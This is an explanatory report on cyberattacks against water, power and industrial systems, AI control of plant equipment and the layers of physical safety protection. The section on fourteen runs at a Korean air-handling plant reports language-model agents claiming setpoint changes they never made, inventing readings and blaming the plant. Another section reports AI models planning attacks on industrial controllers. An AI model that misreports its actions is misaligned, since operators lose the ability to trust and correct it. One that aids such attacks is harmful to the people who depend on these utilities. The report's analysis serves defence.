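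One Minnesota boil-water notice from that month could easily be mistaken for a result of the attack. Maple Plain lost water pressure and issued the notice on 11 and 12 July, about two weeks before the attack. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a failed radio link between the water tower and the treatment works, and to alarms that somebody had disabled. This fault affected the city's water more than the attack later did.

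On 17 July, a power cut at one pump station in the Atlanta area put 47,800 customers, many times the population of Braham, under a boil-water notice, according to the City of Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026).

The FBI and EPA did not say where the flooding occurred, how deep it was or what it damaged, which is the largest gap in the record of what these attacks physically did. The flooding could have been a few centimetres of water in a pump house or something much worse.

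### One hundred systems out of how many?

In late August, CISA said that "over 100 internet-exposed systems" had been targeted nationwide in July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) counts these as utilities in its headline, but one utility may have several such systems. "Targeted" also covers everything from an attempt to a stopped pump. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, although households in Clayton County woke up without water. That outage lasted three hours in the middle of the night, which is a small interruption by industry standards.

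The United States has about 151,000 water systems, about a third of which serve homes all year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). One hundred targets are about one in 1,500 of all systems, or about one in 500 of those serving homes all year if every target was in that group. In Minnesota, which has somewhat under 1,000 such year-round systems, around 3% were targeted.

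None of these percentages measures how many systems could have failed. The intruders seem to have gone after level 3 equipment that was easy to find, so the best denominator would be the number of exposed controllers that run something at a waterworks, but nobody has that number. Cheek's count of 2,945 exposed US controllers from one manufacturer includes factories and other sites. According to WABE, researchers at Georgia Tech found more than 7,000 exposed controllers of various kinds, in airports and hospitals as well as waterworks. After the researchers warned the owners, 30% of them took the equipment off the public internet. If there were a few thousand possible targets, a hundred would be a few percent of them, which is no longer a tiny share.

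What each system lost depended heavily on what its controller did. The FBI and EPA distinguish controllers that only monitored equipment from those that operated it, and say the severity also depended on whether operators could switch to manual operation.

### How often something broke

The table covers the cases above in which equipment was in service or should have been. It leaves out the Aurora test, in which US engineers wrecked a generator on purpose, and Triton, an intrusion into a Saudi plant's safety system. It also leaves out companies such as Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover, which shut down their own equipment after intrusions into their computers.

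| Case | What the equipment did | How long | Lasting damage | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran, to 2010 | Centrifuges spun too fast or too slowly | Short periods over months | Up to about 1,000 centrifuges | Replaced them |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Blast furnace could not shut down normally | Unknown | "Massive", with no details | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers opened; 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours | Some communication devices | Closed breakers on site; manual operation for months |
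| Kyiv, 2016 | Substation shut down | Just over an hour | None known | Restored power manually |
| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 | Chemical setpoint rose; probably no intruder | Minutes | None | Operator changed it back |
| Khuzestan Steel, Iran, 2022 | Molten steel spilled and burned | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Lviv, Ukraine, 2024 | Heating network pumped cold water | Almost 2 days | None known | Repaired the controls and reheated the network |
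| Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | Dam valve opened fully | 4 hours | None | Closed the valve |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Kept generating without remote control | Varied by site | RTUs and a few other devices | Restored or replaced devices |
| Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Brief | One controller | Reloaded saved programs |
| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | Well and treatment plant stopped | About 90 minutes | None known | Restored a backup; manual operation for over a week |
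| Plymouth, Minnesota, 2026 | Lift stations and towers lost their links | About a day and a half | None known | Visited each site |
| Clayton County, Georgia, 2026 | Pump station stopped; cause unconfirmed | About 3 hours | None known | Crews restored pressure |

Excluding Oldsmar, two of the 12 cases involved lasting damage to heavy machinery, and a third, at Khuzestan, may have. In six others, equipment stopped but service returned within two days. In Norway, a valve opened but did no harm. In Plymouth and at the Polish wind and solar farms, the owners lost remote control but service continued.

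If we count sites instead of incidents, loss of control becomes by far the most common result, because the Polish farms alone make up at least 30 sites, and lasting damage accounts for almost none of the total. As with the office building, the answer depends on the unit counted. A grid operator who wants to know what to expect at a typical affected site should count sites, but Natanz alone is enough to show that remote intruders have destroyed a large machine.

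In the three cases of real or possible destruction, the machinery already contained something dangerous, either a rotor spinning at enormous speed or a large mass of molten metal. A pump that stops does nothing further by itself. Three cases are few, and the evidence for two of them is poor, but they are consistent with the idea that the hardware limits how much damage an intrusion can do.

Owners who recovered quickly usually did so because they already had a local switch, a saved copy of the control program, a full tank, or somebody with a key. Several outcomes in the table would have been worse without these. Braham would have lost water when the well stopped if it had not had a water tower. The Polish heat plant might have needed days in December to rewrite its control programs if it had not saved copies.

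Manual fallback also gets harder as the number of sites grows. In Ukraine, Poland and Minnesota, crews from a handful of organisations dealt with their own sites while the rest of the country worked normally. None of these cases shows what would happen if every lift station in a state needed a visit on the same night, or if crews had to keep going for months. Ukraine's electricity companies come closest, but their staff were used to operating old equipment by hand. A more automated company might have had fewer people who knew how.

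### The cases that are missing

Owners and governments keep many incidents secret. Minnesota named only four of its 30 or so affected systems and classed the rest as "nonpublic", according to WNOV. The German steel mill has still not been publicly named after more than a decade. Lee told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector in the July attacks, but no public list includes them. Michigan said that nine of its water systems had been attacked and that all were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The statement does not describe what staff had to do to keep them operating safely.

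Secrecy probably hides mostly minor cases, because a town can conceal a lost connection to a water tower much more easily than dry taps. If so, the table understates how often intrusions cause only a loss of control.

Some attacks go unrecognised, which could bias the record in the other direction. At the smaller Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance on the morning of the attack, so the owner assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other incidents that day, and its analysis took over three months. If the plant had been the only target, the owner might still attribute the stoppage to the contractor.

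Similarly, WSB-TV reported Clayton County's disruption as an ordinary pump station failure on the day it happened. The water authority raised the possibility of an intrusion a week later, after the news from other states, and said only that unauthorised activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption". According to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), Braham first announced that its plant was offline "for an unknown reason". Pumps and radios often fail, so operators reasonably suspect a fault first.

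Recovery can also destroy evidence. The Polish staff, who had 50,000 people to supply with heat, shortened the outage by wiping their controllers and reloading the programs. Most operators in their position would have done the same, but the wipe erased the controllers' logs, and even the manufacturer could not recover them.

Slow damage would be the hardest kind to spot. The centrifuges at Natanz broke while the screens looked normal, in a plant where centrifuges often broke anyway. In the July attacks, at least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites, according to the FBI and EPA. If somebody alters a program so that a pump wears out in two years instead of ten, the owner will most likely assume the pump was faulty and replace it. There is no good way to estimate how often this has happened, if it has happened at all.

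The record mistakenly includes attacks that did not occur, such as those reported in Oldsmar and Illinois, and groups such as Predatory Sparrow have an interest in exaggerating theirs. The 12 cases are therefore good evidence of what remote intruders can do to machinery, but not of how often they do it. The July attacks hit more than 100 systems within a few weeks and could give a better idea of frequency, but detailed public accounts exist for only a handful.

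## How well AI systems can operate industrial equipment

The intruders at Braham and Kyiv only stopped equipment. Running equipment well for months is harder, and the best evidence on whether AI can do it comes from owners who chose to let AI control their equipment.

Engineers have used two different kinds of AI to operate industrial equipment. They train a learned controller for one process, using past data or a simulator, and it outputs numbers such as valve positions. A language-model agent takes in text about the plant, decides what to do and sends commands through software tools, usually without any training on that plant. Learned controllers have run real equipment since at least 2018, while language-model agents are only starting to.

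### Data-centre cooling and a distillation column

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators found that checking and entering the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the program send commands itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

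1. Thousands of sensors sent readings to the program in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of actions would cause.
3. The program discarded actions it was unsure about and any that broke the operators' safety limits, then chose the ones that would use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the commands against a second set of limits and carried them out.

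Operators could take over from the program at any time, and conventional rules would then run the cooling. Google also limited the program to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

When direct AI control began, the cooling equipment used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. These savings don't apply to the computers, which use most of a data centre's electricity. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger saving to extra data, but a comparison with past performance can't rule out other causes, such as better equipment.

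Later trials measured savings against a firmer baseline. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two sites with the building-controls company Trane. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions, which here were choosing setpoints and switching equipment on and off. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the sites were a university chiller plant and a mixed-use building, and the savings came from live comparisons with the usual controls. The survey notes that these were two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

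The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa reports that it let a learned controller set the valves on a chemical plant's distillation column for 35 days in early 2022, while people only monitored it (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been setting its valves by hand around the clock because rain and snow upset the column in ways that conventional controllers couldn't handle.

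Preparing for those 35 days took most of an 18-month project. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They then checked its choices against old records and live readings and asked experienced operators whether they agreed. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place during the run.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller went on to run the column for almost a year, using 40% less steam than manual control, and that the plant's owner then formally adopted it. The controller still worked after staff modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. These are the seller's figures, and the steam saving is relative to people setting valves by hand. The saving would probably have been smaller on a column that already had good automatic control.

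### Advice and direct control since then

Yokogawa's method has since been applied at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers now directly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports early reductions of 10% to 15% in steam and amine use (amine is the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity use. A detailed evaluation is still under way. The company introduced the controllers in three phases, one section after another.

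Other companies use AI only to advise operators. In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemicals company, described a system trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. It recommends settings within seconds, and an operator decides whether to use them. In its first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%.

Suppliers are adding AI agents to control rooms. In June 2026, Honeywell demonstrated agents that act on an operator's behalf when something abnormal happens at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) calls the demonstration a proof of concept and describes the efficiency gain as potential, not measured. Emerson, another supplier, announced agents for its engineering and production software in December (Cassels, 2026, *Emerson adds AI agents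 to engineering, production software*).

Direct control is less common than such announcements suggest. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two employees of an engineering firm that builds control systems, says most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify people. For example, an agent might notice that a machine's failures correlate with the number of cycles it has run rather than its age, and suggest a new maintenance schedule. The paper also says that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers, so official deployments may not include all use.

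Electricity companies are at a similar stage. They use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). An expert told Wilden that one obstacle to wider use is that most of these companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and why it acted. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

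In research, agents have more freedom because the grid is simulated. One agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) could change generation, cut off load and switch lines, then rerun the simulation to check whether the repair had worked. It was tested on 39 failures in networks with at most 57 connection points, whereas a real control room handles thousands.

### Fourteen runs on a real plant

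In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. In each run, the agent had to bring either the chamber's humidity or its temperature into a target band. It could change only one setpoint, and a separate program checked every command against limits on size and frequency before passing it to the controller.

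The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. They succeeded in all eight humidity runs, where the air responded within about 20 minutes, and in four of the six temperature runs. The two failures began with the chamber unusually warm, so the target may have been unreachable.

The checking program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands were for setpoints the agents weren't permitted to change in that run, but nobody had told them which one they could change. Eleven of those 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own notes recommend adjusting in such a case. Another nine of the refused commands would have exceeded the limit on total change.

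The false reports are more worrying. In at least four runs, the agent reported a setpoint change it hadn't made. In one of these runs, it issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, four with invented readings as confirmation. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't changed, it attributed this to the plant. An operator relying on its messages would have believed the agent was controlling the temperature.

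Between 4% and 19% of the factual claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models, lacked evidence, compared with 24% to 68% for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Sol did only the easier humidity task, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Better models will probably make fewer such claims, but an owner can also avoid the problem by reading the setpoint from the controller instead of relying on the agent's report.

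### What a language model doesn't know on arrival

A language model's training data may cover pumps and chillers extensively, but it doesn't include this particular plant. A controller stores each reading and setpoint at a numbered address, and engineers give the important ones names, called tags. Joo and Kim tested how much such information matters by replaying nine situations from the plant's records to four downloadable models.

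When given only addresses and raw numbers, the models avoided the most tempting wrong conclusion about 6% of the time. Adding tag names and units raised this to about 60%, and adding a written description of the plant raised it to 80%. The smallest model scored higher with the description than the largest did without it.

Some of what the description contained would be hard to guess:

- One humidity tag has a name that suggests the wrong location.
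- A sensor in the chamber reads too high, so the operators ignore it.
- The relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, which is where the plant mostly runs.
- A status signal can report normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally.

The staff had learned such things from experience and recorded some in an operating journal. The agents could search the journal but did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When Joo and Kim put the same lessons directly in the instructions, the agents used them readily.

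Larger plants also have piping drawings, lists of interlocks and operating procedures, often in different formats. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) identifies collecting and reconciling these as the main work in deploying an agent. AI can extract some of the information, but people still have to review anything that affects safety. Most of this work is done only once per plant, so it would be less of a burden for a refinery than for a village waterworks.

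Even complete drawings wouldn't show how quickly the process responds. In the Korean plant, raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 degrees, and about a third of that warming comes after the first three hours. An agent that checks after ten minutes might conclude that its command had failed and send another. The successful temperature runs reached the band in about an hour, faster than expected from these figures, so the chamber may already have been warming for other reasons.

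Slow wear on the equipment takes longer still to appear, so even a 35-day test would probably miss it.

### Why fast loops keep ordinary controllers

Language models are also slow. A model in the cloud may take several seconds to answer, and *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) points out that the delay varies. Such a delay would hardly matter for the village tank, whose level changes by a couple of centimetres a minute, but it would make the model useless for controlling a turbine whose speed needs correcting many times a second.

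Errors also add up quickly in a fast control loop. The program that balances PJM's grid runs every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. If a language model did the same job and got one command in 10,000 wrong, it would send about four wrong commands a day. An ordinary controller always gives the same output for the same inputs, and engineers can calculate in advance whether it will keep the process stable. Vyas and colleagues consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models may invent component names or ignore a valve's physical limits.

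AI models usually change the setpoints of fast control loops, much as a human operator does, and leave ordinary controllers to run the loops. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested this approach on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Ordinary controllers adjusted the valves every 36 seconds. The model had no direct access to the valves and could act at most 12 times in 48 hours, by changing one of nine setpoints, switching on ready-made control loops, starting a prepared procedure or shutting the plant down. A separate simulation tested most of its choices by projecting their effects six hours ahead.

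The models stabilised the plant in almost every disturbance that would have shut it down under basic control. They also found causes that a fixed set of rules missed. But the plant's full set of conventional controls could handle the same emergencies. The models started with some of those controls switched off, so part of their success may have come from switching them back on.

The models' mistakes included acting on disturbances that would have corrected themselves, abandoning a correct diagnosis, and upsetting the level in one vessel through a series of changes that each looked safe. The simulation also gave the models forecasts that started from the plant's exact state and included the coming disturbance, an advantage no real plant could offer.

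### AI in the hands of intruders

A plant's owner can give an AI agent drawings and a safe set of commands, but an intruder has to find out how the plant works. Recent tests suggest that AI can do some of that work.

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5%.

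The models produced plans but did not operate any machines. They were also given information about their targets that a real intruder would first have to obtain. Frenos, which sells security testing to industrial companies, did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the results. The results may underestimate the models, since Frenos's researchers used a fairly simple setup and expected better tools to improve the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes an earlier report in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop strategies against controllers used by water companies.

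On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written scripts aimed at a common make of PLC. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies called the threat active, but said the hackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later physical effects.

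### Specialists or knowledge of the plant

Intruders once needed the skills of both a hacker and an industrial engineer, and the shortage of people with both protected industrial equipment. The warning supports the view that AI is ending that shortage. Experts quoted in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) say that people who once had to buy a device or study its manuals can now get much of that help from AI, although the weaknesses they exploit have not changed.

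The opposing view is that the main obstacle has always been knowledge of the particular site, rather than general skill. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) points out that two factories making the same product may have very different control systems. Past intruders spent up to seven months inside a network before acting, partly to learn how the industrial process worked. Even exploring a system can disrupt it, as in 2014, when intruders' software reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident. Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help the best attackers and do little for weaker ones, but the August warning makes that prediction look doubtful.

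Joo and Kim's results support both views in part. Adding tag names alone took the models from almost useless to right more often than wrong, so general knowledge is very useful once the labels are readable. But adding a description of the plant then made more difference than using a much larger model. AI may also make knowledge of a plant easier to acquire, since it can quickly read thousands of pages of drawings and logs, but only if somebody wrote the important facts down and the intruder can get them.

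How much the bottleneck matters depends on the aim. Stopping a well pump takes little knowledge of the waterworks. Intruders disrupted American water systems in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that an AI was operating the machinery. Keeping a distillation column on specification through a winter takes far more knowledge, and Yokogawa needed a year and a half to achieve it with the owner's full cooperation. The shortage of specialists is probably shrinking quickly for crude interference, but for precise or long-lasting control, knowledge of the particular plant still seems harder to get.

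## Safety systems and mechanical devices that limit software commands

Many machines have devices that block or override commands, so knowing a plant well doesn't guarantee control of it. These devices work the same way whether a command comes from the owner's staff, an AI agent or an intruder. Some are programs and others are spring-loaded metal parts, and this difference largely determines whether someone could disable them remotely.

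### One pressure vessel

Suppose a chemical plant heats a solvent in a closed steel vessel. Steam passes through a coil inside, and the pressure rises as the solvent gets hotter. The vessel normally runs at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and its designers allowed for 16. One afternoon the controller's pressure sensor starts to read too low, so the controller keeps opening the steam valve. Several layers of protection could stop the pressure from rising further. (The pressures are illustrative.)

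| Layer | Acts at | What happens | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | 10 bar | A controller adjusts the steam valve | Software |
| Alarm and operator | 12 bar | An alarm sounds, and an operator closes the steam valve from a screen | Software and a person |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | 14 bar | Separate sensors and logic shut a second steam valve | Software or a hardwired circuit, then a spring |
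| Relief valve | 16 bar | The pressure lifts a disc, and vapour escapes to a catch tank | Purely mechanical parts |
| Containment | After a leak or burst | A low wall around the vessel holds the spilled liquid | A passive structure |

ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists much the same layers, but adds process design before them and emergency services after them. Design can matter more than everything in the table. If the hottest steam on the site could raise the pressure in the vessel to only 15 bar, neither a command to the steam valve nor a broken sensor could burst the vessel.

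The SIS has its own sensors because the controller's sensor may be the part that failed. In a common arrangement, compressed air holds the second steam valve open against a spring. When the SIS releases the air, the spring closes the valve. A cut cable or a power failure has the same effect, so most faults stop the heating. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends this fail-safe principle but warns that actuators are often the least reliable part of the system.

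The logic between the sensors and the valve may be either a program in a safety controller or a hardwired circuit in which a pressure switch breaks the current directly. A hardwired circuit contains no program, so someone has to adjust the switch on site to change its limit.

The SIS in this example performs a trip, which acts once the process has passed a limit. HSE says a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it. An interlock acts beforehand, for instance by keeping the hatch locked while the vessel is under pressure, and clears by itself when the pressure has gone.

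The relief valve has no sensor, cable or program. A remote operator could open it by raising the pressure but could not command it to stay shut.

### How often a layer fails

An SIS may wait years before anyone needs it, and a valve that never moves can stick without anyone noticing. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. To find such failures, technicians carry out proof tests, in which they simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give a formula for a single device:

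average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The division by two is there because a failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a device has one such failure per million hours and technicians test it every year (8,760 hours), the result is:

0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

That is about one failure for every 230 times the plant needs the device. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also read the number as the share of time that the protection is out of action. By that reading, the vessel would be without its SIS, at times nobody would know, for about 38 hours in an average year.

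International standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The last column of the table applies the formula to a single device tested yearly.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | In words | Average time between hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 5 to 50 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 50 to 500 years |
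| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 500 to 5,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 years |

The example's value of 0.0044 falls within level 2. Few single devices go long enough between hidden failures to reach the higher levels, so engineers often install several. With three sensors, for instance, the system can trip when any two indicate high pressure, so one broken sensor neither blocks the trip nor stops the plant by mistake.

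The level depends on the testing as much as on the hardware. In one of Green and Bell's examples, a system tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.007, which puts it in level 2. Testing it every two years instead doubles the probability to 0.014, and the system drops to level 1 without any change to the equipment. Tests can also miss faults, such as a valve that moves but doesn't close fully. In another example, a device that starts in level 3 drops to level 2 within ten years if each yearly test finds only half of the hidden failures.

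HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to protection that the plant needs no more than about once a year. A device that acts every week needs a different calculation, based on failures per hour.

Failure estimates for the other layers are rougher. HSE doesn't accept claims that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). It assumes that an operator typically fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, or one in a hundred at best. A table from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, uses a 1 in 100 chance of failure as a first estimate for relief valves, but the published figures it lists range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

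Multiplying these figures estimates how often normal control, the operator, the SIS and the relief valve would all fail together:

11.4 years × 10 × 228 × 100 ≈ 2.6 million years

### Why a deliberate command is different

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Even without an intruder, two layers may fail together because they share a power supply or because one technician set all their sensors wrongly. HSE warns that identical backup processors are particularly prone to failing together, because a fault in one is probably in the other too.

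An intruder who wants the vessel to burst could defeat several layers of protection. If the intruder controls the steam valve, the alarm screen and a networked SIS, only the relief valve is left, and the estimate changes from one burst in 2.6 million years to a 1 in 100 chance per attempt. If the SIS were hardwired, both it and the relief valve would have to fail by chance, and the odds would be about 1 in 23,000 per attempt.

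Even those odds may be too favourable. Engineers size a relief valve for particular events, such as a steam valve stuck fully open, and an intruder might cause an event they didn't consider.

Safety integrity levels are a poor guide to security, because a level 3 system that accepts new programs over a network could be easier to disable from abroad than a level 1 system made of a switch and a wire.

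### Trips, fuses and switches

Many other protective devices come in two forms, only one of which software can alter. A steam turbine that suddenly loses its load can speed up until it flies apart. Many older turbines have an overspeed trip, a bolt held in the shaft by a spring. At roughly 110% of normal speed, the bolt moves far enough outward to strike a lever that shuts off the steam. Newer turbines usually have electronic speed sensors instead, which are more accurate and easier to test but send their readings to a computer.

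A limit switch on a crane detects when the hook has almost reached the top. In some cranes the switch cuts the motor's power directly, while in others it only signals a PLC, which then stops the motor. A bad program could drive the hook into the beam on the second kind of crane, which may look identical to the first.

A fuse contains a strip of metal that melts when the current is too high, and no command can prevent this or restore the strip. An emergency stop button typically cuts power to the moving parts through a hardwired circuit or a safety controller, and someone has to release the button by hand before the machine can restart. The button is of little use at a pumping station with nobody there to press it.

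Most of these devices also limit well-intentioned remote operators. Once a fuse has melted or a trip has latched, someone usually has to visit the machine, as with the boiler reset in the example office.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, shows the danger of replacing hardware protection with software. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and some of the patients died.

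The older machine contained the same software error that contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the effects and nobody was injured. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety depends on the whole system, so software that worked safely in one machine may be dangerous in another.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. After the second accident, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, but four more overdoses followed. The machine gave staff little warning because the excessive radiation overwhelmed its sensors, which then indicated a low dose.

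AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson still found that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

### Digital relays and networked safety controllers

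Electricity companies have also replaced mechanical protection with software. In a traditional protective relay, current in a coil turns a metal disc against a spring. If the current is too high for too long, the disc closes a contact and the breaker opens. An engineer sets the limit with a dial. A digital relay measures the current and voltage and calculates whether to open the breaker. One digital relay can replace a panel of older ones, record what happened during a fault and report many of its own failures, which would otherwise stay hidden until the next test.

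Engineers can often change a digital relay's settings from an office too, which puts the relay at level 2 of remote control. The intruders in Poland in December 2025 disabled protective relays at two sites. They could not have done this remotely to an electromechanical relay, which works with a spring and a disc.

Safety controllers in process plants have changed in a similar way. Many now share a network with the ordinary control system, so that operators can see their status and engineers can maintain them more easily. HSE's guidance seems to predate most of this change. It describes digital networks in protective systems as a novel approach that needs thorough evaluation, and warns that remote diagnostic equipment could change a safety function's software or settings.

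The rules for safety systems now partly address cyber threats. The second edition of IEC 61511, the main international standard for these systems, includes specific cybersecurity requirements (HSE, 2017). NCSC Ireland's *Securing Operational Technology* advises owners to treat the safety zone as the most trusted part of the network and to consider hardwired signals for critical equipment. Many safety controllers also have a key switch that someone on site must turn before anyone can change the program.

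### Triton

In 2017 intruders targeted the safety system itself at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. A June 2021 indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others installed software, now known as Triton, on the refinery's safety controllers. Triton was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, it twice caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the refinery down.

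No court has tested these allegations, and accounts differ on some details. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* attributes the shutdown to another safety system. It also reports that the owner called in investigators only after the second shutdown, so the first may have looked like an ordinary fault, as the stoppage at the smaller Polish heat plant did.

The refinery lost production, but there was no explosion or release. This was partly because the fail-safe design stopped operations when the fault occurred, and partly because the intruders made a mistake. Owners can't count on the next group making one.

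Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* argues that the attackers more likely wanted to prevent a safe shutdown than to stop the plant, which they could have done more easily through its ordinary controls. Disabling a safety instrumented system (SIS) does no damage by itself. In the article's example, a vessel without an SIS would have all its other layers of protection fail by chance only about once in 11,000 years, but an intruder who also controlled the steam valve would not have to rely on chance failures.

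### The Aurora generator test

A generator has to turn in step with the grid before anyone connects it. Utilities had known for years that connecting one out of step could cause harm, according to *NERC Aurora Alert Update* (Francis, 2011), a grid company's presentation to customers. In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used repeated, badly timed switching to strain a 27-ton diesel generator until it broke.

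The breaker opened and closed as designed, and each individual command was one it could accept. Accounts differ on how much protection was in place. Power Magazine reports that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled none of the relays that check whether the generator is in step. *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), from GE Digital Energy, which sells relays, says the switching took place without that check. If Power Magazine is right, ordinary protection permitted commands that could destroy the machine, whereas GE's account would mean the test mainly showed how much depended on one check.

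*Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, identifies a possible gap in existing protection for generators and motors. It adds that a switching mistake could have the same effect as an attack, which gives owners a reason to close the gap even if they don't expect to be attacked.

They were slow to do so. NERC first notified the industry in June 2007. More than three years later, it sent nearly 1,900 power companies and generator owners a recommendation that required progress reports every six months until they had dealt with the problem (NERC 2010). According to EPRI, most utility staff who worked on protection still knew little about the problem in 2011.

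### Protection that no network can reach

Idaho National Laboratory later developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, which began in 2016 with $300,000 of seed money. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, writes that the laboratory's researchers had concluded that nobody could fix every weakness in the software, so critical equipment needed "a physical backstop". The method assumes that a skilled intruder will get into the network. It has four steps:

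1. Choose the few operations that must not fail.
2. Find out which equipment, systems and suppliers they depend on.
3. Work out how an adversary could cause the worst result.
4. Remove or interrupt the digital routes to that result.

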